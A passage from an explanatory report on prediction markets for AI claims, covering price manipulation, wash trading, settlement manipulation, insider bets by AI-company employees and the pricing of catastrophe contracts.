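Google's price rose from about 25% to 80% in the hour after GPT-5's launch. With *b* = $1,000, a buyer could cause the same rise for 1,000 × ln(0.75/0.20) ≈ $1,320. With *b* = $100,000, the same rise would cost about $132,000.

The $1,320 buys 2,485 Yes shares at an average of 53 cents. If 25% was the right probability, those shares are worth about $620 on average, so the manipulator can expect to lose about $700. A trader who knows that 25% is right can expect to make the same $700 by buying No shares until the price is back where it started. Holding the price at 80% for 30 days against one such correction a day would cost about $21,000 on average, still far less than that full-page advertisement.

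*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls *b* a subsidy, because a higher value makes the price harder to move but increases the operator's possible losses. In a two-outcome market that starts at 50%, the operator can lose at most *b* × ln 2, or $693 when *b* is $1,000. An operator would have to risk losing almost $700,000 on that one question to make the push from 25% to 80% cost $1.3 million.

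Polymarket began with an automated market maker but now uses an order book, a list of the offers traders have posted. The number of shares offered at each price determines how much money it takes to move the price, as *b* does in the formula. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares at each of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 cents, and the next offer is at 80. Buying all of them costs $2,500 and raises the price to 80 cents. If sellers offered only 100 shares at each price, the same move would cost $250.

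Sellers are especially likely to withdraw offers just after a launch. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* notes that people who post offers in an order book can change or cancel them when news arrives, which an automated market maker can't do. A few traders also supply most of the depth. In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, a study of 1.2 billion trades, Qin and Yang (2026) found that 1% of the addresses that post offers accounted for 84.1% of the volume from posted offers.

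Thin trading doesn't always make forecasts worse. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) argues that noisy trading conditions lead to noisier prices. But Qin and Yang found smaller forecasting errors in markets with wider gaps between buying and selling prices. They think these are niche markets dominated by specialists, while casual bettors go elsewhere. That could be true of some AI contracts, though the errors may also have been smaller because the questions were easier.

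### Biases that nobody intends

Racetrack bettors tend to pay too much for unlikely winners and too little for likely ones, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for this bias in 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, and purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. The evidence for the loss on longshots is weak, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. When they grouped related contracts and gave each group equal weight, longshots earned 4.1 cents per dollar. The results for technology contracts also depended on the weighting.

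A large loss per dollar can reflect a small error in probability. If shares that cost 5 cents lose 19.3% on average, the true chance is about 4%. Qin and Yang, who counted each trade equally, found that shares with an average price of 5.2 cents paid 5.0 cents on average, and those with an average price of 85.2 cents paid 86.2 cents. Someone checking a developer's claim can usually ignore differences of this size.

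Errors that vary by subject are more serious. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, using the equation

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *s* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the price and *P* is how often the event happened. If *a* is zero, a slope *s* above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. On Kalshi, political prices were generally too close to 50%, and weather prices were too extreme in the last two days. A separate check without the equation found that a price of 75 cents corresponded to a probability of 89% in politics but 69% in weather.

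Le also found that prices were closer to 50% when the outcome was further away. The average slope on Kalshi rose from 0.99 in a contract's last hour to 1.32 more than a month before the end. In that earliest period, the slope ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports. Le did not measure AI separately. If AI contracts behave like one of the subjects in the study, and *a* is close to zero, a price of 70 cents more than a month ahead could correspond to a probability anywhere from 69% to 81%.

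The price of a contract with a deadline depends on both whether and when traders expect the event to happen. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) separated the two by comparing Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, traders gave a 20% chance to a strike by that date and a 75% chance to one by the end of the year. These prices implied that a strike that year was likely and that, if it came, the chance of its coming by the end of February was 0.20/0.75 ≈ 27%.

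Traders were much better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. One day before the first public reports, prices favored the correct outcome for 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, compared with all 51 interest-rate decisions whose dates were known in advance.

AI releases are rarely on a public schedule, so contracts on them are open to the same misreading. A bet that GPT-5 would be released by 5 August 2025 lost, while the same bet with a 15 August deadline won. A low price in the earlier contract was not evidence that OpenAI lacked a working model. Observers should check the whole series of deadlines before concluding that traders disbelieve a company.

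High accuracy figures can also mislead. Fan and colleagues report that Polymarket advertised an accuracy of 90.4% one month before settlement, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. But someone who always predicted No would have been right 74% of the time, because that share of the site's settled Yes/No markets had ended in No. Traders can therefore look good at rejecting bold claims about AI without knowing anything in particular about those claims.

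### Money tied up for years

A contract on a distant event is also worth less than the event's probability suggests, because the payout is years away. At 4% interest, a dollar due in ten years is worth 1/1.04¹⁰ ≈ 68 cents today. A contract with a 60% chance of paying that dollar is therefore worth about 41 cents, and reading that price as a probability gives an estimate 19 points too low.

The price could also be too high. The No contract has a 40% chance of paying and is worth 27 cents. Polymarket will always exchange a dollar for one Yes share and one No share, so the two prices have to add up to about a dollar. A trader who believes the chance of Yes is 60% will buy Yes below 41 cents, and will buy No when Yes costs more than 73 cents, because No then costs less than 27. If Yes costs between 41 and 73 cents, the trader does better to leave the money in the bank, unless the platform pays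 interest on stakes.

A price can therefore be wrong by more than ten points for years without anyone having a good reason to correct it. For a contract that settles in a month, the same calculation gives a range of only 59.8 to 60.1 cents. The problem hardly affects the monthly contracts on which model is best, but it would affect a contract on whether a model will cause a disaster within ten years.

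### Wash trading

Wash traders inflate a market's volume by buying and selling among accounts they control, without taking on any real risk. This can mislead people, who often treat high volume as a sign that a price reflects many traders' judgment. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimated that such trades made up nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025.

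Their method starts with the observation that wash traders close their positions soon after opening them, so as not to tie up money. Honest traders do this too, but they deal with many strangers, while wash traders deal mostly with one another. Each account therefore gets a starting score between 0 and 1 for how much of its trading takes place in markets where it closes out. The researchers then repeatedly replace the score with

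new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of trading partners)

until the scores stop changing. An account with a starting score of 1 keeps it if all its partners also score 1, but falls to 0.55 if its partners score 0.1. The researchers flag a trade when both accounts score above a threshold, which varies by market between 0.8 and 0.99.

In a market on American job growth, Sirolly and colleagues found 95 shares that moved through a chain of accounts at 98.5 cents each, at first every 10 to 14 seconds. Each account sold its shares for what it had paid. Polymarket charged no fees at the time and didn't check identities, so this cost almost nothing. The researchers think some users expected the site to reward active accounts with a new cryptocurrency.

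The estimated share of wash trading peaked at almost 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period it was 45% in sports, 17% in elections and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. The study gives no figure for AI. Nobody can check the estimates against a list of known wash trades, and the researchers stressed to Fortune (2025) that they are not definitive. Fan and colleagues later applied the same method to geopolitical contracts and flagged 13.8% of the shares traded.

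Wash trading makes a price look better supported than it is, though it doesn't necessarily make the price wrong. It can also draw attention to a market, because Polymarket's home page ranks markets by the last day's volume by default. Someone who liked the odds on an AI company could use fake trades to show them to more people. Wash trading has probably become more expensive since Polymarket introduced fees in early 2026.

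### Why manipulation might fail

Hanson has argued for years that attempts to manipulate prices can make them more accurate, and he called prediction market prices "especially incorruptible" in the Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*. A manipulator who buys at too high a price offers a profit to anyone who knows better, which attracts people willing to do research. Hanson and Oprea (2009) modeled this mathematically in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. In their model, traders who are uncertain what price the manipulator wants allow for the average push, so that average push has no effect. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can improve accuracy by making informed trading more profitable.

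In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter paid some traders a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that the other traders allowed for this bias, so the manipulation failed. Traders in AI contracts could also allow for bias, since they know that a developer would like its own odds to be high. But they would have to guess whether the developer was trading.

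Early evidence from real betting also suggested that manipulation doesn't last. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed $500 and $1,000 bets at racetracks and then cancelled them. The bets visibly moved the odds but had a net effect close to zero on other people's betting.

In October 2004, the trader who attacked Bush's contract took its price from 54 to 10 within minutes. In an event study of the minute-by-minute prices, Rhode and Strumpf could no longer distinguish the effect from noise five minutes after the attack began. An attack the previous month had lowered the price by 13 points, and its effect lasted about 45 minutes after the selling stopped. Rhode and Strumpf also made random trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, during the 2000 election. Those trades came to about 2% of total volume, and prices typically recovered within a few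 hours. In the large election betting markets that operated in New York from 1880 to 1944, the effects of suspected attacks faded within days.

### Pushes that lasted

Manipulators in laboratory markets did much better when Deck and colleagues gave them stronger incentives. Eight traders each received a private clue about which of two events would happen, and each clue was right two thirds of the time. Observers watched the market and bet on which event would happen. A manipulator knew the correct event, had plenty of money, and earned more the more the observers bet on the wrong one. Under these conditions, the observers could no longer get useful information from the market.

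The experiment favoured the manipulators by design, and it used only one group of traders for each set of conditions. But it may be the closest match to a developer's position, because a company that expects millions from good publicity would hardly notice losing a few thousand dollars on the bet. The manipulators mostly affected completed trades, and the open offers in the order book remained informative. Someone who suspects manipulation should therefore look at the open offers as well as the latest price.

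The largest field test is Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). In each of 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. They included only markets where moving the price that far would cost at most 200 units of Manifold's play money, worth $2 as a donation to charity.

Immediately afterwards, prices in the two groups they had pushed were about 10 points apart, after adjusting for small initial differences. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders undid less than half of the change in two months.

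Recovery was faster in some markets than in others. The figures below are the share of the push that had disappeared after one week.

| Feature of the market | With the feature, or above the median | Without it, or below the median | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
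| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but all five differences are in the same direction. They also fit a simple explanation. Traders correct a price when they are paying attention and have independent information about what it should be. Without that information, they may treat the price itself as evidence and adjust their beliefs toward it.

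Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. When Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed 110 prices by 4 points each. The prices again recovered only partly over the following week. The pushes cost $15.72 on average and $1,729.20 in total.

These pushes may have lasted because they were small. A rise from 50% to 55% looks like an ordinary change of opinion, but when a price falls from 54% to 10% in three minutes with no news, every trader can see that something odd is happening. In a quiet market, a developer could probably make itself look slightly stronger than a rival for a few weeks quite cheaply, though creating a sensational headline would take a more conspicuous move.

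*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for much richer manipulators in a computer simulation of an election market. The simulation added a large trader with a biased opinion to a market of ordinary bettors. The trader moved the price temporarily, by an amount that depended on the trader's share of the money and the size of the bias. The effect lasted longer when other bettors followed the price or were slow to learn. By that reasoning, a $10,000 bet could move the price a lot in a contract like the $24,000 one on GPT-5, but very little in a presidential election market.

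A large one-sided bet isn't necessarily an attempt to deceive. In 2024, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump and temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. Trump won, so anyone who had lowered those odds to correct for the supposed distortion would have made a less accurate forecast.

### Manipulating the settlement

A manipulator can try to change the number that determines who gets paid, instead of misleading other traders. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found strong evidence of this in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. Each contract paid a dollar if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of the five minutes than at the start. Someone who held the contract could buy Bitcoin on an ordinary exchange in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting price.

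After Polymarket launched the contracts in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before settlement. The rise was largest when the outcome was close, and Bitcoin's price partly reversed soon afterwards, which it would not have done if traders had been acting on real news. Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In those periods, sides priced at a 90% or higher chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the late push went against them, compared with 1% for such sides in normal periods.

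The study identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators based on their profits, so some may have been lucky rather than dishonest. Together they gained $8.2 million from the manipulated periods over about two months. But the pattern almost vanished when Polymarket changed the rules in August to settle on an average price, soon taken over 60 seconds. With that window, a push in the last ten seconds could move the result only a sixth as much. A group of 921 accounts, picked out in the same way, made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

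Contracts on the best AI model also depend on a single reading of Arena's table. Its scores combine thousands of votes, so last-minute votes have less effect than last-minute Bitcoin trades, but they could still decide a close race. Averaging the scores over the last week of the month would make a late push less effective, but a developer could still start that week by entering a version tuned to please voters.

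Developers can influence some settlements simply by choosing when to release a model. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-5 by a few days, the contract on its release by 15 August would have paid nothing. Delaying a major product to win a contract with $1 million of trading would make no business sense, but moving a launch from the first of the month to the day before a contract settles might cost nothing. American law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", which is hard to guarantee when one company controls the event.

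### Would an AI contract recover?

The best-model contracts have much of what helps a price recover. They settle every month, so a trader who corrects a false price doesn't wait long for the money. Anyone can check Arena's leaderboard to see roughly what the price should be. The busiest contracts also attract far more traders than Rasooly and Rozzi's Manifold markets, which averaged 27. They are much smaller than the 2004 election market, which had more than $15 million of trading, but the quick recoveries on the Iowa exchange suggest that a small market can recover too if its traders are well informed.

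The fall in OpenAI's odds from about 75% to 14% after GPT-5's launch looks more like a response to the Arena scores than manipulation. A manipulator could have caused a similar fall in a thin market, but other traders would then have had good reason to buy OpenAI's shares back.

Prices are most vulnerable to manipulation in the first hour or so after a launch, before Arena or any other tester has published a score. Pushing the price then would be cheap because traders may have withdrawn their offers, and the false price would be hard to refute because nobody outside the company knows much. The push would also be well timed for publicity, since journalists are already writing about the release. A reader can reduce the effect by using an average price. If someone keeps a contract's price at 80% for 45 minutes and it spends the rest of the day at 25%, the day's average is 26.7%. Averaging doesn't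 help against a small push that lasts for weeks.

Contracts on vague abilities or distant promises are always more prone to mispricing because they have few traders and no leaderboard to check the price against. The long wait for a payout also makes correcting a wrong price unprofitable.

The manipulators in these studies were researchers, political gamblers and Bitcoin traders, not AI developers. A developer who tried to manipulate prices on Polymarket would be hard to identify, because the site's public records show account addresses rather than names. Even finding out which side started a trade takes some work. Qin and Yang recovered this from blockchain records, and found that a standard method of inferring it from price changes was no better than chance, with only 49.83% accuracy.

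Suspicion alone can make a market less useful. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran an experiment in which managers used market prices to make decisions. When the managers suspected manipulation, they trusted the prices less and made worse decisions, even if nobody had manipulated the market. A rumour that an AI company was betting on itself could therefore lead people to ignore an accurate price.

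## Traders with inside information

An AI developer's employees are usually the first to know whether a claim is exaggerated, because they have seen the failed test runs as well as the published ones. If they bet on what they know, prices would reflect evidence the company had not released. But such a bet can breach an employee's duty to the company and break the law, and it takes money from people who don't know they are betting against an insider. If enough of them stop trading, the insider has nobody left to bet against, and the price stops being informative.

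### OpenAI and Google

In early December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported. The trades would look the same whether the owners worked at OpenAI, knew someone who did, or followed rumours.

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI didn't disclose the person's name or trades. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, the data firm Unusual Whales had also flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events since March 2023, held in 60 cryptocurrency wallets. Nothing in the report links these positions to the dismissed employee.

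The Google case has gone furthest. On 27 May 2026, American prosecutors announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he looked up confidential data in an internal tool, then traded on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, the account allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on Google's Year in Search, its annual list of popular searches. One was that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of the year, when prosecutors say other traders gave him almost no chance.

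Most of the money probably went on safer bets. If nearly all the bets won, the account paid an average of about 70 cents [2.75 / (2.75 + 1.2)] for each share that paid out a dollar, so other traders already thought many of these outcomes likely. The average would be lower if the account staked the same money more than once.

Google put Spagnuolo on leave and called such betting a serious breach of its policies. According to *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (Allyn, 2026), the company also said he had used a tool available to all employees to find marketing material. Many other employees could therefore have placed the same bets.

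In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they don't outright deny that he made money from internal information, but argue that American commodities law doesn't cover the bets. No ruling had emerged by early December, and the charges remain allegations.

### What the bets were about

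The AlphaRaccoon account had also bet on an AI model. It reportedly won over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0, according to Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*. The known and suspected insider bets on AI companies include these:

| Bet | Money involved | Who placed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman returns to OpenAI, November 2023 | Won over $16,000 | Unknown; one new wallet that never bet again |
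| OpenAI launches its web browser, 2025 | $309,486 staked | Unknown; 13 new wallets in the last 40 hours |
| Gemini 3.0's launch window, November 2025 | Won over $150,000 | AlphaRaccoon account |
| Google's Year in Search, late 2025 | Won about $1.2 million | AlphaRaccoon account; allegedly a Google engineer |
| OpenAI releases a new model by 13 December 2025 | Won over $13,000 | Unknown; four accounts |
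| Undisclosed | Undisclosed | An employee whom OpenAI dismissed |

The bets whose subject is public concerned dates, a personnel decision and a list of search terms. None was about whether a capability or safety claim was true. Insider bets on other topics show a similar pattern. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date.

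A bet on a launch date is very weak evidence of the model's quality. A long delay may be a sign of trouble, but a company can also release an overrated model on time. An employee who bets on the date may work in marketing and never have seen a test result.

Insiders have good reasons to prefer betting on launch dates. These bets settle within days, and someone who has seen the launch plan can be almost certain of the outcome. An employee who knows that a test score is misleading will rarely find a contract that lets them profit from knowing it. The closest are contracts on Arena's leaderboard. Arena sends developers private scores for their unreleased models, so an employee could know roughly how a model will rank before the public has seen it, but a bet based on those scores would reveal only what voters like.

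The rewards are also small compared with the risk. A trader can win only what other people have staked, and the four GPT-5.2 accounts each made a little over $3,000 on average. Few people would risk a well-paid job at an AI company for that. Senior researchers have the most to lose, and they are also the people who know most about whether a claim is sound.

Even when insiders trade, their bets can give the public little warning. The new wallets bet on OpenAI's browser less than 40 hours before its launch. An insider who cares only about profit may wait until a day or two before an announcement, because that leaves less time for plans to change or for other traders to catch on. Such short notice would be little help to a customer deciding whether to build a business on a model.

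### Sorting insiders from lucky guessers

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what an account bought and when, though not who owns it. The law professors Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for suspicious patterns. They gave each combination of a wallet and a market a score based on five signals:

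1. The bet is large compared with other people's bets.
2. It is large compared with the trader's own usual bets.
3. It is profitable.
4. It comes shortly before the event.
5. The trader bets heavily in one direction.

They flagged 210,718 combinations, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million. That win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance in a test against randomly reshuffled data.

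These numbers are good evidence that some traders know more than others, but they are a poor estimate of how much insider trading there is. Profitability is one of the five signals, so the method partly selects bets because they won. The reshuffling corrects for this only if it applies the same selection to the shuffled bets. A 70% win rate is also not unusual by itself, since shares that cost 70 cents should win about that often.

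The flagged combinations made only about $680 each on average. There were more than four for every wallet in the study, although someone with one secret from work should need only one market, or a few closely related ones. Many of the flagged traders were probably just skilled. Mitts says in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that he would count the forecasts of traders who built detailed models of the 2024 presidential election as nonpublic information, because nobody else had them. Mitts and Ofir call $143 million a lower bound because they left out sales and small positions, but it could easily be too high as an estimate of profits from misused secrets.

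A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026), whose results Nechepurenko summarises, examined 1.72 million accounts with $13.76 billion of trading. To test whether each account's record was better than luck, they randomly flipped the direction of its trades. About 3.14% of accounts, or 54,000, were an informed minority that accounted for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. Only 1,950 accounts, about one in 900, looked like possible insiders. These had opened shortly before one event and become inactive after it, crypto.news reported.

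If few traders are insiders, even a good screen for insider trading will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to an insider, and that a screen catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 80 of the 100 insiders and 999 of the other 99,900 accounts, so only about 7% of the flagged accounts (80 of 1,079) would belong to insiders. An investigator would need other evidence, such as an employment record or a log of who opened which file, before accusing anyone.

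Luck is hard to rule out when a wallet has made only a few bets. ACDC, a research group, looks for wallets that trade in few markets and win more than 75% of their longshot bets. Its paper *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* defines a longshot bet as more than $2,500 staked at 35 cents or less. Someone who makes two unrelated bets at 35 cents has a 12% chance of winning both and having a perfect record. One person can also open 13 new wallets and make a single guess look like bets by many people.

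Traders who copy suspected insiders cause more false positives. Before Google published its 2025 list, users of the chat service Discord were telling one another to look at AlphaRaccoon's bets. Large traders also followed suspected insiders into military markets, according to ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. The copiers make large, well-timed, one-sided bets that win, so they trigger most of the same alerts without having inside information. But copying does help the price reflect the insider's knowledge faster than one person's money could.

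Nechepurenko tried to measure leaks from prices alone. The score is the share of a contract's total price movement that happens before the news:

leak = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, rises to 50 cents before the announcement and then pays a dollar, 30 cents of the 80-cent rise came before the news, so the score is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. The score works badly for bets with a deadline. The price of a contract on a launch by 15 August should fall each day that nothing happens, and that fall can hide a leak. Of 12,708 markets on subjects where insiders might trade, only 88 gave a usable score, and only 12 gave a score that changed little when Nechepurenko slightly shifted the assumed time of the news. Across 32 markets linked to documented insider episodes, the method produced one valid score, 0.012. A steady price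 before an AI launch is therefore weak evidence that nobody leaked the date.

### The case for letting insiders trade

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people who want accurate prices should want insiders to trade. The law professor Henry Manne made a similar case for company shares in 1966. On this view, the purpose of a prediction market is to reveal information, and banning trades by the people who know the answer defeats that purpose. Someone who trades on a secret moves the price toward the truth without having to persuade anyone or give their name. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, used to argue much the same. In interviews quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, he praised the site for giving people a financial reason to share what they know.

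Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that 1,950 suspected insider accounts moved prices seven to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but that this trading was too concentrated on isolated events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy. That accuracy seems to depend mainly on people who are good at forecasting, so a successful ban on insiders would probably leave most prices about as accurate as they are now. The exceptions would be questions that outsiders can't research, such as those about a developer's unpublished test results.

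The main economic objection is that insiders drive others away. Suppose a professional trader offers to buy and sell shares in an event with a 50% chance. A fraction *k* of the customers know the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, the next customer buys with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. If it isn't, the next customer buys with probability (1 − *k*)/2. By Bayes' rule,

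P(event | customer buys) = (1 + *k*)/2

With 10 insiders among 100 customers, the professional has to sell at 55 cents or more and buy at 45 cents or less to avoid losing money. At those prices, an ordinary customer loses an average of 5 cents a share. If 75 of the 90 ordinary customers stop trading, insiders make up 40% of those who remain. The selling price then rises to 70 cents, the buying price falls to 30 cents, and the average loss grows to 20 cents a share. More customers leave, and eventually the insiders have nobody to trade with.

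An observer learns more from each trade as the share of insiders rises. To raise the estimated chance from 50% to 90%, purchases must outnumber sales by 11 if 10% of traders are insiders, but by only three if 40% are. A market with many insiders can therefore be accurate for as long as it survives, which may be one reason Qin and Yang found smaller errors where the gap between buying and selling prices was wide. Someone who wants the information could cover the losses to insiders, as the operator of an automated market maker does. A regulator or a large customer could do this for a contract on an AI claim, but they would be paying employees to break their promises to their employer.

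Letting employees bet on inside information could also cause problems within a company. An employee who can profit from a failed launch has a reason to let it fail, or to keep quiet about a problem until they have placed a bet. Managers would probably share test results with fewer people, which would make it harder for colleagues to notice exaggerated claims. At an AI developer, where safety work depends on staff reporting problems early, these problems may matter more than the money other bettors lose.

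### The current rules

American insider trading law developed around shares. Anthropic's employees have been fully subject to it since the company's listing, so an employee who sells shares because of bad, unpublished test results could be breaking the law. Betting contracts mostly fall outside securities law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, polices them under an anti-fraud provision, Rule 180.1. Under this rule, a person is liable for knowingly trading on important nonpublic information, or passing it on, in breach of a duty of trust (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

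Trading on lawfully obtained information remains legal, so a researcher can test a public model and bet on the result. The rule may not cover a developer that bets on its own launch date, because the developer hasn't taken the information from anyone. Laws against manipulation might still apply.

The CFTC's authority depends on whether these contracts are swaps, a class of financial contract whose payoff can depend on an outside event. Spagnuolo's lawyers argue that a definition broad enough to include his bets would also cover a charity raffle. They add that he is a foreigner who used a foreign platform, since a Panama-based company runs Polymarket's main site. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, the authorities point to Polymarket's New York headquarters and the staff there who created the contracts.

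His lawyers' third argument is that the search list had no commercial value to Google. Wire fraud requires the stolen information to be worth something to its owner. That argument would be harder to make about an unreleased model's test results. The first answer on whether these bets are swaps may come from another case. A US soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is due to stand trial in New York, and the judge has left that question for the trial, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*.

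The platforms tightened their rules in early 2026. Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, reports that Kalshi fined a user who had traded on information from a job with the YouTube star MrBeast, and began blocking politicians and athletes from certain markets. Polymarket now forbids trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by anyone who can influence the outcome. The last rule would cover a chief executive who sets a launch date. OpenAI and Google forbid staff to use confidential information to bet. The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were extending their share-trading policies to prediction markets.

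Enforcement should become easier on regulated American exchanges. A CFTC rule of 23 November 2026 requires them to start filing each trader's occupation and employer within 12 months of its official publication, according to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*. An investigator could then list every OpenAI employee who had bet on an OpenAI launch. The files won't identify an employee's friends or cover Polymarket's offshore site, where most of the documented suspicious trading took place.

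### Reporting a false claim instead of betting on it

An employee who knows that a claim is false can also report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. A whistleblower would receive $2 million to $6 million from a $20 million penalty, far more than anyone could win by betting on most AI contracts. The law protects whistleblowers from retaliation, while an employee who bets on the same knowledge risks dismissal and prosecution.

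A whistleblower's report can contain much more information than a market price. The whistleblower can include the test results, point out the misleading sentence and explain what the company left out. If an employee instead bets $5,000 against the company, the public sees only a slightly lower price, which a rumour or a rival's new model might equally have caused.

But whistleblower laws cover only some kinds of exaggeration. A company that publishes its best test score and omits the others may have misled people without breaking any law. The protection is better suited to serious safety claims. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, barred large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protected staff responsible for assessing such risks if they reported violations to the authorities.

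Reporting can still be costly and slow. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel departing employees' shares if they criticised the company, though it said it had never done so. An investigation can take years, and regulators usually keep it confidential, so customers may learn nothing while they are deciding whether to trust the claim. A bet would affect the price at once, but employees at AI companies seem to have bet mainly to profit from knowing launch dates a few days early.

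## Safety claims and contracts designed to test them

None of the known insider bets on AI companies was about whether a model was safe, and outsiders would find it even harder to bet well on that question. Disasters are rare, so forecasts of them are hard to score. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who own no shares in the company. The best evidence about the risk is usually confidential.

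Suppose one forecaster gives a company's models a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster and another gives them 0.1%. Ten years without a disaster would raise the odds in favour of the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.999¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.09.

Shareholders bear only part of the harm because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $200 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion, or 1% of the share price. A share price with daily noise of 1.5% often moves by 1% on a day without news.

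### Betting on a catastrophe

A contract could address the risk directly by paying a dollar if no catastrophe happens before a given date. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, and let *v* be the value of a dollar after one, relative to its value if none happens. The contract is worth 1 − *p* to its owner, because it pays only if all goes well. A dollar in cash is worth (1 − *p*) + *p* × *v*, because its owner still has it after a catastrophe. Ignoring interest, the fair price is the ratio of the two:

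price = (1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + *p* × *v*)

| Chance of catastrophe | Money worth twice as much afterwards | Worth the same | Worth half | Worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 cents | 99 cents | 99.5 cents | $1 |
| 10% | 82 cents | 90 cents | 95 cents | $1 |
| 50% | 33 cents | 50 cents | 67 cents | $1 |

Money might be worth more after a disaster that left people poor but kept shops and banks open, and the price would then exaggerate the risk. If nobody would survive a catastrophe to spend the money, a contract that pays a dollar if it doesn't happen is worth the full dollar whatever the probability, because the cash a buyer gives up would be worthless in exactly the cases where the contract doesn't pay. A contract that pays if the catastrophe happens is worth nothing.

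The same reasoning applies to shares. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* mentions an Anthropic researcher who put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. That estimate would give an investor who agreed with it no reason to prefer cash to Anthropic's shares, since extinction would make both worthless. They might save less overall, which is why some economists have looked for signs of the risk in interest rates instead. Contracts can only price harms that would leave the winners able to collect and spend their money.

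### Incidents that nobody had noticed

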